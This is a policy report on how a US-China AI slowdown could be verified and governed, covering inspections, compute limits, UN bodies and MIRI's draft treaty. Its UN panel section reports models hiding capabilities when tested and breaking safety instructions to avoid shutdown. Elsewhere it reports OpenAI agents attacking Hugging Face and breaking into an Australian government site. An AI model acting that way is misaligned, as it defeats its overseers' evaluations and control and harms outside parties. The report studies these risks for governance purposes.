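Relying on insiders to report secret projects could work well against a company that hides one from its own government. It is much weaker against a government that runs the project itself, picks loyal staff and can imprison anyone who talks. An American researcher who discovered a secret programme would probably find it easier to go public than a Chinese one, so Beijing would learn more from insiders than Washington would. Intelligence agencies might make up some of the difference, but they can't easily share their findings without exposing their sources.

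Embedded evaluators would have much better access. They could read a lab's internal messages, review its code and watch how its staff use new models. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that an unapproved training run would be extremely hard to hide from inspectors who could enter labs and data centres, question staff and examine the hardware. Inspectors could also use AI agents to search company records.

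The current version is weak because the evaluators are not fully independent. Sinha points out that a bank examiner works for the regulator, while an AI lab invites its own evaluators and keeps a limited power to redact what they write. He also cites the investor David Sacks's complaint that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic. Beijing would have even less reason to trust an American nonprofit's report on an American lab, and Washington would not accept a Chinese evaluator's report on DeepSeek. The evaluators would have to come from the rival country or from a body that both countries trusted.

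### The hardest case: AI that does AI research

Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be much harder to check than a cap on training. AI agents do research by reading, reasoning and writing code, so the chips that run them do the same kind of work as chips serving customers. Sinha writes that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks exactly the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

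The experiments can also be small. Scher cites a study of the technical innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers made about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Limiting the connections between chips would not help either, because the experiments would fit easily inside one group of 128 chips.

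Inspectors could use software to scan users' requests and the models' answers for signs of forbidden research. Many AI companies already screen for dangerous requests this way. But a cheater could disguise the research or run AI agents on unmonitored chips. Because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, monitoring would have to cover nearly every suitable chip in the country.

It is more promising to check for new algorithms when labs try to use them at scale. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so a lab has to test them on many more chips, and it needs a large cluster to train a better model with them. Inspectors could review all training on large, declared clusters for methods that nobody had used before the agreement. A lab might still discover a better algorithm in secret, but it would have trouble using it to build a much stronger model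 without a large hidden cluster.

How much protection a limit on compute gives depends on whether automated AI researchers would still need a lot of it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the disagreement over this question. If progress requires large experiments, the limit would hold back even a lab with millions of automated researchers. If those researchers could design and choose experiments much better, they could manage with fewer chips, and the limit would slow them less.

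Automating AI research would also leave fewer people who could report a secret project. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for a government to keep track of most of them. Once AI systems can do the research alone, a secret project would need chips but hardly any people. An agreement would therefore be easier to check if it took effect before labs had fully automated their research.

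To verify a waiting period, an embedded evaluator could check the lab's access records for the date researchers first used the new model, but this check would miss a secret copy on other chips. A limit on the share of research done by AI would be harder to verify, because a lab could change how it counts the work. According to Sinha, Amodei concedes that limits on what goes into AI development may be "gameable".

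### Can inspectors check a lab without learning its secrets?

Monitoring gives the other side access to things a government wants to protect. A frontier model's weights fit on a few storage drives, and an inspector who copied them would give a rival the results of years of work. Training methods are even easier to steal, since a researcher can remember an important idea. Companies would worry about their customers' data, and armed forces would worry about any military work in the same data centres. A register of chip locations would also give a rival a list of targets in a war.

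Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. The problem could be worse for AI than for missiles, because an inspector can count missiles without learning how to build one but may learn how to build a lab's model by reading its code.

The main remedy is to have machines examine the secrets and give inspectors only the result. For example, a secure computer could check whether a lab's code complies with the rules without showing the code to anyone. Nvidia's recent chips already offer a form of this, called confidential computing, which runs only approved programs and hides the data from the chip's operators. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a determined state. Both countries would also have to examine the checking equipment for hidden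 functions.

Relying on AI chips to report their own use would take more trust than there is now. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, including tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Beijing is therefore unlikely to accept an American chip's report about itself, and Washington would be just as suspicious of a Huawei chip. Separate monitoring devices that engineers from both countries had designed and inspected would be easier to accept.

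A high limit on compute would let each country keep more chips away from inspectors. If the limit were 10<sup>26</sup> operations, each country could keep 5,000 H100s at military sites that no inspector entered, because those chips would need about 19 months to complete a banned run. If the limit were 10<sup>24</sup>, the same chips would finish in six days. A low limit would therefore require inspectors to enter the sites that governments least want to open.

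### How long would a full system take to build?

Avellar and Grunewald believe the United States would need about a year to introduce their methods for locating chips and checking buyers. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-proof monitoring device in less than two years, and then fit it to existing chips. They expected most other methods to need years of research. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that, with serious effort, governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres "within a few years". This assumes that they build special-purpose checking hardware and a shared, secure data centre. Baker and colleagues set no date, but warn that a cheat could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

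These estimates come from researchers who want the technology to succeed, and no government has yet committed to building the whole system. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a blog post by advocates of the idea, reports that pilot projects are under way. A pilot with a cooperative company is a much easier test than one against a state trying to cheat.

Physical access could replace some of the missing technology. If both governments let inspectors live at data centres, read records and interview staff, the inspectors could begin checking declared sites without new devices. Governments that insist on more secrecy will have to wait for better equipment.

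How soon inspectors discover a violation matters too. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause during which labs stop improving their models but keep adding chips. The follower starts six months behind. At the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. Two years later, the added chips would let it catch up in less than six months, so the leader would have less time to find out and respond.

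Monitoring has to become more intensive as that time shrinks, and in Gan's example, after about 19 months it costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, while doubling it makes an agreement unworkable from the start. Gan stresses that the figures are illustrative. They assume, among other things, that compute doubles every six months, so a pause that also limited new chips could last longer.

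If the model is right, the two countries could begin before all the technology is ready. Fairly crude inspections might be enough in the first months, when a country that cheated would need a long time to catch up, and the two countries could use that period to install better equipment. They would have little time to spare if a full system takes several years and the first agreement holds for only 19 months.

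They could therefore start the technical work before agreeing on any limit. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare ways of verifying limits on automated research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) discusses a Cold War precedent, the Joint Verification Experiment. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured an underground explosion at each, to compare methods for checking a limit on the size of tests. The two governments had signed a treaty setting that limit in 1974, but it did not enter into force until 1990, after they had agreed on how to verify it.

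## What has the United Nations done about AI, and what powers does it have?

The United Nations has set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting where every government can discuss it. No UN body appears to have asked any country to slow AI development. Only the Security Council could order a slowdown, and either the United States or China could block the order alone.

### What the UN Charter allows

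The UN Charter, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty, gives its two main political bodies very different powers. All 193 member states sit in the General Assembly, with one vote each. The Assembly can discuss almost anything and make recommendations, but members have no legal duty to follow them. Its binding decisions concern the UN's own business, such as its budget and the creation of new panels.

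The Security Council has 15 members, five of them permanent: the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council can declare something a threat to peace and then order measures ranging from economic sanctions to military force. All UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions. A decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. An abstention does not count as a veto.

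Suppose France proposed that the Security Council order every country to stop training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The order would fail if either the United States or China voted against it, even if the other 14 members voted for it. If both abstained and nine others voted for it, the order would bind them both.

| What the UN could do | Who would decide | Could the United States or China stop it alone? |
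|---|---|---|
| **Hold a Council meeting on AI** | Nine Council members | No, the veto does not cover procedure |
| **Recommend a pause** | The Assembly | No, but neither would have to obey |
| **Draft a pause treaty** | A conference called by the Assembly | No, but the treaty would bind only countries that joined |
| **Order a pause** | Nine Council members | Yes |
| **Punish a country that broke the order** | Nine Council members | Yes, unless they had agreed to automatic sanctions |

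The Council could therefore impose a pause only if neither the United States nor China vetoed it. By then the two would probably have made their own deal, which the Council could extend to other countries. It did something similar in 2004, when it ordered all states to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. A resolution like this on AI could require every government to limit training on its territory, so the United States and China would not have to negotiate separately with each country that hosts data centres.

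The Security Council would first have to call frontier AI a threat to international peace. The Charter does not define such a threat, and in 2014 the Council called the Ebola epidemic in West Africa one. The legal test is therefore a smaller obstacle than the politics.

If the United States or China later broke the pause, it could veto any punishment by the Security Council. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided this problem. If a party to the deal complained that Iran had broken it, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in September 2025, over Russian and Chinese objections. A pause agreement could copy it, but the United States and China would have to accept in advance that they could not block sanctions on themselves.

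When a veto blocks the Council, the Assembly can recommend sanctions. In May 1951, while Chinese troops were fighting UN forces in Korea, it recommended an embargo on shipping arms and strategic materials to China. The United States and its allies applied the embargo, but the Soviet Union and its allies ignored it.

The Assembly can also start treaty negotiations without the most powerful states. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. A pause treaty without the United States and China would likewise bind mostly countries that train no frontier models, though it might still put some moral pressure on those two countries.

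### What the Assembly agreed in 2024 and 2025

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States led the March resolution, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, which had more than 120 co-sponsors, including China. In the resolution's strictest passage, the Assembly called on countries to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. China led the July resolution, on help for developing countries, which had more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States. In it, the Assembly asked for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which fits Beijing's complaints about export controls.

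Neither resolution covers military AI or limits how capable a model may become, so their wide support is weak evidence that governments could agree on a slowdown. The resolutions do show that the United States was willing to lead AI work at the UN as recently as 2024.

In September 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. In it, they committed to creating a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. Both ideas came from an advisory body that Secretary-General António Guterres had set up in October 2023, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026).

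The Assembly created both the panel and the Dialogue on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, again by consensus. The panel's 40 experts assess the risks, opportunities and effects of AI, and governments discuss policy at the Dialogue. Iraq's delegate spoke for the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that negotiates alongside China. The delegate stressed the need for help with building AI capacity and a real say in AI governance, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

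The resolution excludes military AI from the work of both bodies. The Assembly handles that subject separately, and in December 2024 it asked governments for their views on it in another resolution. This division would complicate a slowdown, because armies and civilian companies can use the same model. If a government moved a training run into a military programme, the run would fall outside the panel's remit.

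### Why Washington voted against the panel

The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members. The United States asked for a recorded vote and lost it by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay also voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 members did not vote. Newsday reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the organisation to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Ukraine's much narrower complaint was that the expert nominated by Russia had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints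 Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

The American objection is weak against the panel itself, which cannot regulate or stifle anything. It makes more sense as a worry about what might follow, because governments often use shared scientific findings to justify rules. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published its first assessment in 1990, and governments signed a climate treaty two years later.

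China's representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", which is consistent with Beijing's view that wider access to AI matters more than limits on it. We can therefore infer little from China's vote for the panel about whether it would support a slowdown organised by the UN.

### What the scientific panel found

The panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. Its members come from every region and do not represent their governments. Two are American and two are Chinese, including Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud business. The report reflects a broad consensus, but members did not have to endorse every point.

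The panel found that outsiders mostly have to trust developers on safeguards. Companies largely design the tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. The panel contrasted this with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies test. Even a company's best efforts may fall short, because models can detect when they are being tested and hide what they can do.

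The panel says there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that cases of agents not following them are accumulating. In laboratory experiments, models have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The risk of losing control grows significantly as developers give agents more freedom, and developers lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems. Within two weeks of the publication of the panel's findings, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

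The panel also considers recursive self-improvement. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, which would make control harder. But the evidence is mixed. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, agents outperform human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but succeed less often on eight-hour tasks. The panel treats these results as a minimum because models have since improved.

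These findings support much of what Amodei and Bengio say about the danger, but the panel gives no probability or date for a disaster. Bengio, its co-chair, told reporters that capabilities might keep growing exponentially or level off, according to IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference*. A plateau would give other countries more time to catch up. It would also weaken the case for a slowdown, since progress would already have slowed on its own.

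The panel says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about several subjects, including how far AI could help private groups start a pandemic and how well existing AI governance works. It counted more than 40 kinds of governance instrument, from laws to company pledges, and found that developers and governments rarely measure the real effects of these instruments. It therefore has little evidence for judging whether a pause would work.

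The panel calls the central problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time they have it, they may be too late to act. Supporters of a slowdown can argue that it would give governments time to get that evidence. Opponents can reply that governments would be giving up large benefits because of dangers that nobody has measured properly. The panel does not say whether acting too late or giving up those benefits would do more harm.

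The panel writes that rapid, coordinated action on shared standards could help countries and companies avoid a "race to the bottom". It neither recommends nor assesses a slowdown, because its mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, a rule the IPCC also follows. Bengio said that recommendations would politicise the work and "pollute" the panel's ability to provide evidence.

This restriction probably helped experts from rival countries agree on the science. But the co-chairs also speak publicly for themselves. When the report came out, Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, said the risks "to our species" were too high, according to the United Nations (2026). Bengio asked the Security Council in September for licences and compulsory insurance. A government that dislikes these opinions could use them to dismiss the panel's findings.

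The panel's dependence on published information is a more serious limitation. It brings together existing research and has no power to enter a lab or demand a company's internal results, so its knowledge of frontier models comes largely from the disclosures it considers inadequate.

The panel also works slowly compared with the pace of AI development. Its first full report should be ready for the next Dialogue in May 2027, according to CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The preliminary report cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continues, the tasks will become about three to six times as long in the ten months between the two reports. The panel plans shorter briefs in between, but the topics it has announced so far do not include loss of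 control.

### What governments discussed in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations came from 163 countries, and the more than 3,000 participants included over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The European Union's representative called it the first meeting of all UN members on AI governance (*Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026).

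The Dialogue reached many countries that had been left out of the major discussions of AI governance. The panel cites a UN count of 118 countries, most of them in the global South, that are not engaged in those discussions. Even if all of the other 75 or so UN members sent delegations to Geneva, close to 90 delegations must have come from the 118.

The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, identified four areas where views were converging, listed in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

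- AI holds great promise for development but has wide-ranging effects, and countries need the capacity to use it as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, throughout an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a place for all of them to meet.

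Slowing AI development is not among these points or the meeting's four official themes, which were the opportunities of AI, the gaps between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights (United Nations (2026)). Speakers could have raised a slowdown under safety, but it was clearly not a main subject.

The points also leave out red lines, meaning things no AI system should do or nobody should use AI for. IISD reports that Guterres had named red lines in his speech as one of four priorities, along with safety, capacity and transparency. Global Partners Digital (2026), a civil-society group, had urged the co-chairs to include them in the official outcome. Their absence from the areas of convergence suggests that governments did not agree on them.

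The gap between rich and poor countries helps explain why the meeting produced so little on limits. Many governments without a frontier lab, like the members of WAICO, mainly want access to AI. But they also have reasons for caution. According to the panel, the global South has fewer resources to protect itself from misuse. These governments might support a slowdown that came with guaranteed access to existing AI.

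### What the Security Council heard

The Security Council first met on AI in July 2023, when China's representative said the technology should not become a "runaway horse". The American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired another meeting in December 2024, and South Korea held one in September 2025. None of these meetings led to a resolution on AI.

France called the meeting of 23 September 2026, the day before Xi visited the White House. According to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down as needed and asked for four things: agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to evaluate models and verify agreements, and international reporting of serious incidents. Apart from incident reporting, these match the two least demanding levels of his plan for agreements with China. He did not ask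 for the third level, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, perhaps because he judged that the Council's members were not ready for it.

Altman asked for cooperation in more general terms. He said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that governments accountable to their people must help shape them. According to Reuters, he reminded the Council that rival countries had worked together before when faced with a powerful new technology. The Indian Express does not report him asking for any specific limit.

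Bengio told the Council it faced a threat that no member could contain alone. As the Council met, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave reporters in New York an example. He said an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website in June and reached non-public files.

The governments replied very differently:

| Country | What its representative said |
|---|---|
| **United States** | The Council and similar bodies should share best practices and not set up a global regulatory scheme |
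| **China** | Countries should improve regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, and give development and security equal weight |
| **France** | Governments should create an international framework to regulate AI |
| **Britain** | Governments cannot leave public protection to technology companies, and Britain will put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 |

The American position was consistent with Trump's speech to the General Assembly the day before, in which he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand", and that each government should therefore build up its own expertise. Guterres had used almost the same words in July to argue for the UN panel. Both have a point, but national expertise alone would not settle disagreements between governments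 that do not believe each other's tests.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, sounded more willing to cooperate than Kratsios, but he did not offer to limit Chinese development. He supported emergency response and better regulation, and China could do both while training larger models every year. France and Britain want stronger rules and have vetoes, but a veto only blocks decisions, so they cannot use it to force the United States or China to slow down.

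### The call for red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which Ressa announced at the UN. It asks governments to reach a political agreement on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its supporters include Csaba Kőrösi, a former president of the General Assembly, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the body that polices the chemical weapons ban.

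The signatories left governments to choose the red lines but suggested some possibilities, such as banning AI control of nuclear weapons, systems that copy themselves without permission, and systems that people cannot shut down.

A red line is different from a slowdown because development can continue at full speed on anything it doesn't prohibit. But some red lines would slow frontier labs. If a developer had to prove before training that people could always shut a system down, it might have to wait years for the necessary research. A ban on putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons would hardly affect the labs. Governments are therefore more likely to agree on red lines that do little to slow development.

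By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement the signatories wanted. The closest they had come was promises by American and Chinese presidents to keep humans involved in decisions about nuclear weapons and, according to Bessent, in major military actions. These promises cover only two countries and include no enforcement. Guterres, who has pushed hard for global rules, leaves office on 31 December, the day of the deadline.

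### What the UN contributes now

The UN already provides an assessment of AI that experts from rival countries wrote together, and a meeting that every government can attend. Both could help with a slowdown. The assessment would give negotiators a common description of the risks, and the meeting would let countries without frontier labs say what they want in return for supporting limits.

The panel does not test frontier models, set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, inspect data centres or require countries to report AI accidents. The General Assembly could widen its mandate by majority vote, for example to collect incident reports from willing governments, and neither the United States nor China could veto the change. But most of the important information is inside American and Chinese labs, so the reports would be of limited use unless both governments took part.

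The UN is therefore better suited to bringing more countries into a slowdown than to starting one. The American government rejects UN rules on AI, and a meeting of more than 160 delegations is badly suited to settling technical limits between the United States and China. If those two reached a deal, however, other countries would be more likely to accept it after a UN debate in which they had a say. Checking compliance would still require inspectors and technical staff that the UN does not have for AI. Either the UN would have to hire them or governments would have to create a new agency.

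## Could an international agency run or enforce a pause?

An international agency could run a pause that the United States and China both wanted. Its staff could keep a register of chips, approve training runs and inspect data centres. But the agency could not force either country to comply, because no international body has that power over the two strongest states.

### Four designs

| Design | Who sets the limits | Who inspects | What happens to violators | What non-members may do |
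|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agency like the atomic one** | Governments, by treaty | The agency's staff | The agency reports them to the Security Council | Anything, unless members refuse to sell them chips |
| **US-China treaty that others join** | The two powers | Each other, through a joint body | Sanctions, or the other power resumes training | Nothing above the limit, if both powers enforce it |
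| **Middle-power coalition** | Its members | Members, inside the coalition | Trade penalties | Anything, but they lose trade with members |
| **Shared laboratory** | The laboratory's board | Its own staff, plus inspectors elsewhere | Loss of access, plus any treaty penalties | Depends on whether the laboratory has a monopoly |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the most popular model for such an agency. OpenAI's leaders suggested something like it for superintelligence in May 2023, and Guterres welcomed the idea a month later. The IAEA enforces no rules of its own on who may have nuclear weapons. Governments set those rules in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, and the agency checks that countries without the weapons do not make them. The treaty lets five countries, including the United States and China, keep their arsenals and choose which of their sites to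 open to inspectors. An AI agency would have to subject these two leading powers to the kind of mandatory inspections that the treaty requires only of countries without nuclear weapons.

Under a US-China treaty, the two powers would restrain themselves first and then persuade or press others to join. A middle-power coalition would instead begin with countries that have no leading lab. They would agree not to build superintelligence, to stop selling AI hardware and software to countries that refused to join, and to stop buying AI services from those countries.

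Such a coalition would control most of the chip supply chain if the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined. China already cannot buy the best chipmaking machines, so the pressure would fall mainly on American labs. But the United States helps to defend all four countries and could offer each a separate deal to leave. Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers to use their leverage instead to help the United States beat China in AI, because America needs them for that. This might improve their position in the race, but it would not slow AI development.

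A shared laboratory could work alongside other developers or replace them. CERN, the European physics centre, pools its members' money and does not stop anyone else from doing physics. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to build advanced AI. Only an exclusive laboratory like this would amount to a pause, because governments would have to shut down all other frontier training. Inspectors would still be needed to find secret projects, and the laboratory's own scientists might build something they could not control.

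### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The most detailed plan for a US-China treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), whose four authors all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody can predict which training run would produce superintelligence, the plan would limit computing power and treat any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build it.

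| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| **Up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations** | No approval needed |
| **10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup>** | Advance report, approved methods only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| **Above 10<sup>24</sup>** | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| **Further training of a finished model, above 10<sup>23</sup>** | Banned |

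These limits are low. GPT-4 took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, over ten times the maximum, and DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the maximum. People could keep using such models but not substantially retrain them. The limit on further training is meant to prevent developers from improving existing models that way, as Zhipu and Moonshot did in 2026.

Owners would have 120 days to move every cluster bigger than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, into a declared and monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Sixteen of them would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Companies could still own their chips and run existing models on them. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making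 AI chips.

The draft also restricts research. The areas listed in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) include more efficient AI chips, training spread across distant sites, and methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Officials could monitor or ban work in these areas. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal.

An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, supervise training and keep the list of approved methods. Its director could change the compute limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

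The Council's consensus rule makes enforcement much weaker. If a member suspects a secret site, the host country must open it within 24 hours, but only after the Council has approved the inspection. The United States or China could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory. These inspections are modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which go ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes to stop them. The proposal reverses this default. Each of the two powers could also block a finding that it had broken the rules. A refusal would at least be a warning, since both countries would keep spying on each other and receive all of the technical body's data.

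If other measures failed, any member with credible evidence that a country was trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions" against it, ranging from cyberattacks to destroying data centres. The attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly, limit harm to civilians, and stop once the danger was over. The other members would promise in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but the United States or China could veto a finding against itself.

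A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice, and North Korea invoked that provision in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test.

### Objections to the draft

The ban on research is the most controversial part, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such bans are normally a bad idea. They defend this one by pointing out that the computing power needed to reach a given capability has been falling by about two-thirds a year. If that continued, a job that takes 16 H100s today would take about five next year and 0.2 in four years, roughly the power of one home computer. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary people's machines. In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the computing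 power needed to match an existing capability might fall 60-fold a year, in which case a home computer could do the job in about one year instead of four.

The calculation shows that a limit on compute alone would not last, but not that a research ban would work. Officials would have to decide which ideas bring superintelligence closer, and a general improvement in training can help medical software as well as a frontier model. The authors admit that a few people with common hardware could pursue a new approach to AI unnoticed.

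A cheat would not need many chips to break the limit. About 130 H100s could complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 90 days, using the fast, low-precision arithmetic that Scher and colleagues assume. They expect intelligence agencies to find sites with 10,000 chips but are unsure about sites with 1,000. But the low limit leaves a margin of safety. A secret run slightly above it would produce a model weaker than many already in use, and a run the size of today's largest would still need a site that is hard to hide. This margin lasts only if training methods stop improving, so the compute limit depends on the research ban.

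The authors want governments to prepare for a halt that could last decades. They doubt that anyone can make superintelligence safe soon, and they think letting AI systems do most of the safety research is too risky. Amodei doubts how much researchers can learn from weak models, which is a reason against such a long halt. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, but either the United States or China could veto any exception.

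The case for accepting all this rests on a small chance of an enormous loss. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent risk of extinction is unacceptable. Aditya Sinha objects in The New Indian Express that this kind of reasoning can justify any pause if the loss is large enough, and that the people who want the pause are the ones who estimate the loss. Scher and colleagues rely partly on a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The survey shows that the worry extends well beyond MIRI, but it did not measure the risk itself.

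A final objection is that no government would sign. MIRI's *The Coalition* acknowledges that the political will does not exist yet, but cites rivals who joined forces against a common threat, such as the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who suspended their civil war to fight Japan, and the United States and Iran, which both fought Islamic State. In these cases the enemy had already taken territory, whereas superintelligence is still a forecast that many leaders do not believe.

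MIRI therefore suggests reaching the agreement in stages. The United States and China would first begin tracking chips at home and promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. Then they would open secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits only after that. The incident channel the two governments announced in September 2026 belongs to the second stage, although they have not completed the first.

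### How earlier agreements compare

In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed that a UN authority own or manage all nuclear activity that could threaten world security. Under his plan, no country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States, then the only nuclear power, would give up its bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

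A shared laboratory with a monopoly on frontier AI would be the closest modern equivalent of the Baruch Plan, and it would probably revive the argument over who goes first. China already objects to accepting limits while the United States keeps its lead and its chip controls. But in 1946 only the United States had the bomb, and the Soviet Union had nothing to trade. The United States and China now both have strong labs, so they could slow down in matching steps. Governments would also have to take over private companies, a problem Baruch mostly did not face because the American bomb programme already belonged to the state.

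Inspectors of a pause could work like the IAEA, which monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras and about 23,000 seals. Like nuclear material, advanced chips are scarce, expensive and made in a few known plants. But a model's weights, unlike uranium, can be copied in hours. The IAEA's record is also imperfect, since India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs outside the NPT and North Korea left it. The world has survived nine nuclear powers, but Scher and colleagues at MIRI consider even one superintelligence as dangerous as a large nuclear war. If they are right, a similar record would be too poor for AI.

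The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has more relevant experience of private industry. It inspects commercial plants whose products have peaceful uses, while protecting company secrets. It also verified the destruction of every stockpile that its members declared. Governments gave up these weapons partly because the weapons had limited military value, but they expect AI to bring wealth and military power. Enforcement still failed against Syria, which joined in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons. In 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the UN investigation that identified the users.

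**Limiting only what outsiders can see.** The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years about inspections under a nuclear test ban. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven a year and the Soviets offered three. The negotiators then left underground tests, which would have needed inspectors, out of the Partial Test Ban Treaty and finished it in less than two weeks. Radioactive fallout declined, but testing moved underground and continued for decades. Similarly, governments could quickly agree to ban the largest training runs, but labs might then put more effort into small experiments and automated research, which outsiders cannot see. The test ban still helped because fallout was itself harmful, but a ban on large runs would reduce risk only if smaller ones were safer.

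The first SALT agreement, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count. It did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both sides added thousands of warheads. Better algorithms could undermine a limit on AI training in the same way. MIRI's research ban and adjustable limits are meant to prevent this. But the United States and the Soviet Union had roughly equal forces in 1972, so neither had to accept permanent inferiority, whereas a freeze on AI today would leave China behind.

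**Trade and money.** The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has the best record of the six. Members stopped trading these chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, which made staying out expensive. In 1990 they also agreed to cover the extra cost to poorer countries of switching to substitutes. China and India joined soon afterwards, and by 2009 every UN member had ratified the treaty.

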